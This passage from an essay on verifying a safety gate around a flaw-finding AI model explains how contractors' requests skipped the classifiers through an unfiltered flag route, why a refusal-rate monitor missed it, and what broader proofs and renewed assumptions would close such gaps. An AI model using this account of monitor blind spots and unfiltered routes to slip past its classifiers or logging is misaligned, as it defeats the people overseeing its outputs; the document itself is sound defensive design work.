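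A proof about the code might have done better. To complete it, the engineers would have had to write down an assumption about the line that reads the flag, such as that only internal testers can set the flag. A reviewer could then have asked for evidence. This is the best reply to the sceptics, because an ordinary test can pass without anyone writing down such assumptions. However, the reply holds only if the proof covers the software that served the contractors.

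Fernandez recommends monitoring the share of requests the gate refuses or sends to a person, with an alarm if the share drops. In a simulation where the filter affected more requests in each of five batches, the alarm went off in the second batch, when the filter affected a quarter of requests. But this monitor counts only the decisions the gate makes. The contractors' requests never reached the classifiers, so only a comparison with total traffic would have revealed them.

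The sceptics are therefore mostly right about this failure. A complete list of routes would have done more to prevent it than a theorem about the routes Anthropic had already considered.

### A more convincing proof

For the flaw-finding model, a more convincing proof would show more broadly that no answer leaves any machine that can decrypt the weights unless the classifiers have scored it and the log has an entry for it. The description of the system would then have to include test servers and contractors' tools as well as the public service.

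The proof should cover the code of the small program that enforces the gate, for any number of users and versions. If proving the code is impractical, the developer can compare it with a proved model on millions of random requests, as Amazon did for Cedar. The checker should also reject a set of broken designs, including one with an unfiltered route.

The developer should then replay real records through the description. The records should come from the machines that run the model, so that the replay fails if an answer was released without a matching score.

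Some assumptions will remain, as they do for seL4. Each should have evidence that somebody renews regularly. The examples below are invented:

| Assumption | Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Only internal testers can send unfiltered requests | A list of accounts that used the setting, compared with staff records | Every day |
| Every machine with decrypted weights runs the proved code | Attestation reports | Whenever a machine starts |
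| Neither approver can sign for the other | Key records and a drill | Every three months |
| The classifiers miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 known attacks | New attacks written by outsiders | Before every release |

The release manifest could include the hash of the description, the proof and all these settings, so that adding a flag would require a new check.

Soni's experience suggests that a team can maintain such checks as the software changes. The original invariants held through six later releases, while the number of tests grew from 122 to 563. But all of these results come from Soni's own tests, a limitation Soni calls fundamental. Before customers rely on a proof of the flaw-finding model's gate, an outside team should rerun the checks and add broken designs of its own.
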